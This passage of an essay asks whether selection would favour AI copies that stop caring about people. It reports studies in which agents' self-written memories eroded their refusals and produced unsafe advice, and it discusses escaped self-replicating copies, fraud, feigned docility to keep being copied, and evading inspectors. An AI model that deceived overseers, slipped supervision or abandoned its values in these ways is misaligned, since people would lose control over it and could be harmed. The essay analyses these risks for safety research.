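where $r$ is how closely the two animals are related, $b$ is the benefit to the one that gets help and $c$ is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Between two exact copies of an AI, $r$ is 1, so they should help each other readily. Between an AI and a person it is 0, and no benefit is large enough. People are more closely related to cows, as Hendrycks notes, and that hasn't done the cows much good.

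### How fast an uncaring variant would spread

The economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model, though evolutionary biology has many such models. A very simple model shows what must be true for Hendrycks's argument to hold.

Suppose a copy that cares about people spends 2 per cent of its resources on them, and so leaves 1.96 copies per generation. A copy that doesn't care leaves 2. If one copy in a thousand starts out uncaring, the ratio of uncaring to caring copies begins at 1/999 and grows by a factor of 2/1.96 each generation. The two kinds are equally common after $n$ generations, where

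$$\frac{1}{999}\left(\frac{2}{1.96}\right)^n = 1, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 999}{\ln(2/1.96)} \approx 342.$$

After another 342 generations, only one copy in a thousand would still care.

No population could double 342 times, because a single copy would then have about $10^{103}$ descendants and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. The result therefore applies only to a population that has reached its limit, where new copies keep replacing old ones and the two kinds compete for each vacancy. If an AI filled the available chips and its original copies kept running, there would be no vacancies, so selection could not favor either kind.

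The time required depends heavily on what caring costs.

| Share of resources a caring copy spends on people | Generations until half the copies don't care | Time at one generation a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 5.5 years |
| 2% | 342 | 28.5 years |
| 0.1% | 6,903 | 575 years |
| One billionth | 6.9 billion | 576 million years |

The last row uses Christiano's highest guess at what a powerful AI would give up by sparing people. If he is right, the amount is so small that an AI could easily spare them, and selection against doing so would be extremely slow. In a population of a million copies, chance would have far more effect than the tiny advantage of not sparing people.

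However, selection acts on what each copy loses compared with its neighbours, which could be far more than a billionth. If one of two automated factories on Earth limited its waste heat so that people could survive, it might produce a tenth less than the other, even though the limit would hardly affect an economy spanning the Solar System.

### Exact copies

Perfect copying would remove the variation that selection needs. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution requires copying that is accurate but not flawless. They cite complex cells, which miscopy at most about one in ten billion DNA letters. Even at that rate, a human genome of three billion letters would pick up an error roughly once in three copyings.

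Computers can do much better. A program can check a copied file by calculating its *checksum*, a short number that depends on every part of the file, and comparing it with the original's. With a good 256-bit checksum, a randomly damaged file has about one chance in $10^{77}$ of passing. Random damage is also unlikely to produce a working model with slightly worse values.

An AI that valued its goals would have a reason to run such checks, because a changed copy might work against those goals. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could keep the same values in force for an extremely long time. This would be easiest if the goals were stored in a separate file that the system never altered as it learned. Current models have no such file. Whatever goals they have depend on the same weights as their abilities, so training a model to do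 something new can also change its goals.

Checksums also protect only the files they cover. The agents in Zhou and Freeman's tests gave their successors notes, which can change what a copy does without changing its weights. Checksums also wouldn't help if a copy replaced its model with a newer one that had different goals.

### Agents that keep learning

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether an agent stays safe as it learns from its own work. They had an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4 per cent when it had its notes. Its weights stayed the same, so a checksum on them would not have detected the change. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references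 rather than rules raised the refusal rate to only 66.9 per cent.

In another experiment, a customer service agent dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored their ratings in memory. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Shortly before that round, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. In an invented medical case, an agent whose memories favoured reassurance advised someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

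Changes to the weights had a more gradual effect. Models that set themselves coding exercises and trained on the results became less safe as training went on, even when the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. Someone checking the training data for dangerous material could therefore have missed the problem.

In a follow-up from the same Shanghai laboratory, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the memory test on 11 newer models. Without the memories, no model gave more than one unsafe answer in the ten customer service cases. With them, ten of the models gave unsafe answers in at least nine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in customer service or the other three fields. Learning from experience therefore doesn't have to make an agent less safe, though the test doesn't explain why this model's answers stayed safe.

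In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each agent could rewrite the file of instructions that described its character. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried to trick them with malicious instructions planted in web pages. All four resisted better than before, but the test used only 30 attacks, and two of the models resisted just one more. The agents may have learned caution from what they read, since 34 of the site's 100 most popular posts were about safety. Agents that began with strict safety instructions mostly left their files unchanged, which is consistent with the idea that a system can protect the values it starts with.

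None of these agents was competing to leave copies, and the researchers wrote the memories for the 11-model test themselves. Handing out too many refunds also doesn't show that an agent has stopped valuing human life. The experiments are better evidence of how quickly an agent's behaviour can change. Three rounds of note-taking had a large effect on one agent's refusals, whereas selection against a trait with a 2 per cent disadvantage takes hundreds of generations.

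The *Price equation*, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, separates the two processes:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

$z$ is the share of its resources that a copy spends on people, $w$ is the number of successors it leaves, and $\Delta z$ is its successors' share minus its own. Bars and $E$ denote averages over the population, and Cov measures whether copies that spend more on people leave more successors. The first term therefore measures selection, and the second measures change from parent to successor, including anything learned and passed on.

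If half the copies spend 2 per cent on people and half spend nothing, the average is 1 per cent. Selection alone lowers it to about 0.99 per cent in one generation. If each copy that spends on people also learned to spend a tenth less and passed that on, learning would lower the average about ten times as much as selection does. Learning could just as easily raise the average. In both cases, learning would supply the variation that exact copying removes.

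### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what decides which members reproduce. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet it has produced many gentle and obedient breeds, because breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce. Today's AI models are domesticated in the same sense, since people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. In their view, Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

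The objection is a good one, and the model above can include it. Suppose someone removes a fraction $q$ of the uncaring copies each generation before they can reproduce, and leaves the caring ones alone. The uncaring copies then grow by a factor of $2(1-q)$, which is less than the caring copies' 1.96 if $q$ is above 2 per cent. Removing 3 of every 100 uncaring copies would therefore be enough to reverse the trend.

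People may also select for dangerous traits, as they do when they breed fighting dogs, and an army might select the most lethal AI. Hendrycks expects competition to make companies accept less oversight. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power became safer despite competition because customers and regulators demanded it. They concede, though, that AI has many more uses and that its inner workings are harder to understand.

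A selfish AI might also pretend to be docile so that people would keep copying it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but an AI could get selfish goals from training and then pretend to be docile.

Once a system copies itself outside human control, people no longer select which systems get copied. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which "go feral", competing and reproducing without supervision, could be a grave danger. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who considers Hendrycks's argument fairly weak, doubts that such a population would matter much unless it was superintelligent. Its members would constantly have to avoid removal while improving as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. This is a strong objection to fears about a few escaped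 copies of a mediocre model, but it doesn't apply to a system that already has its own chip plants.

Boudry and Friederich have a better argument for such a system. They ask why an AI far more intelligent than people would leave its development to blind selection when it could choose which copies to make. If one system controls all the copying, it probably wouldn't do so. If many systems compete, each might see that the competition was destroying something they all valued, yet be unable to stop it alone. Fishing fleets have depleted fish stocks in much the same way, although the crews could see the catch shrinking.

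### Substrate needs convergence

Forrest Landry, a philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, who writes online as Remmelt, think that even a well-meaning system in full control would eventually make Earth uninhabitable. They call their theory *substrate needs convergence*, where the substrate is the physical material a system is made of. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Remmelt argues roughly as follows.

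1. A self-sufficient system has to keep replacing its worn-out parts.
2. The parts and software change as the system learns and rebuilds itself.
3. Some of them have side effects that make their surroundings better for producing more of the same. These become more common, whether or not the system intends it.
4. Machines need different conditions from people, and can tolerate temperatures and pressures that would kill them.
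5. No control system can detect and correct all the side effects, so the ones it misses build up until people can't survive.

Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such a system is not to build it.

Remmelt uses the parasite toxoplasma to illustrate how something simple can overcome a more intelligent host. The parasite changes a rat's brain so that the rat no longer fears the smell of cats. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host.

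The argument depends mainly on the fifth step. *What if Alignment is not enough* states this step more strongly, claiming that protecting a system's goals from evolution always takes more control than any system can have. A commenter replied that this may be true over infinite time, when everything possible happens, but that goals would drift on a timescale that matters only if a superintelligence were too incompetent to monitor itself properly.

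A commenter on Remmelt's post suggested that copies could repeatedly check one another's entire software and shut down any that had changed, or that the AI could put most of its machinery on uninhabited planets. Remmelt answered that correcting a flipped bit is easy compared with correcting a neural network's mistakes or the combined side effects of a whole industry. Checks also let through whatever they can't detect, so in the earlier example, the uncaring copies that survived would increasingly be those the inspector found hard to recognise.

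Remmelt is right that a checksum can't show whether the air is safe to breathe, but the system could also monitor the air, the water and people's health. It wouldn't have to correct every side effect, only keep the conditions that matter to people within survivable limits. Remmelt replies that there are too many subtle conditions to control. Yet a side effect that eventually killed everyone would presumably make many people ill first, and a system that cared about them would have time to look for the cause.

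The 500-year figure is also weakly supported. Remmelt gives reasons why machines might evolve faster than animals, such as quicker reproduction and ready-made software, but no calculation that leads to 500 years. The theory identifies a real pressure that a self-sufficient system would have to keep resisting, but it doesn't show that resistance must fail.

### When drift would be likely

The goals of escaped copies that paid their own rent would be especially prone to drift. Each copy would learn different things and pass them on, and a scruple could cost it a large part of its income. Suppose that in the earlier example of rented chips, fraud pays $3 an hour and honest work pays $2, so dishonest copies double every month and honest ones every three months. The ratio of dishonest to honest copies would then quadruple every three months. If one copy in a thousand was dishonest at the start,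 dishonest copies would be the majority after about 15 months, when the whole population would be only about 65 times its original size. Selection this strong can change a population before it reaches its limit.

Drift would be much less likely in a self-sufficient system that controlled all its own copying. It could keep an unaltered original, use it to test each new version and its notes, and withhold chips from any version that failed. The main danger would be a change that the original couldn't recognise, or one it approved because the new version was more capable.

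Several independent systems, each with its own factories, would be harder to keep stable. If one stopped spending 2 per cent on people, it would gradually outgrow the rest. The systems could prevent this by agreeing to spend the same 2 per cent and jointly cutting off any that didn't. Every system would then grow by a factor of 1.96, and caring about people would no longer be a disadvantage.
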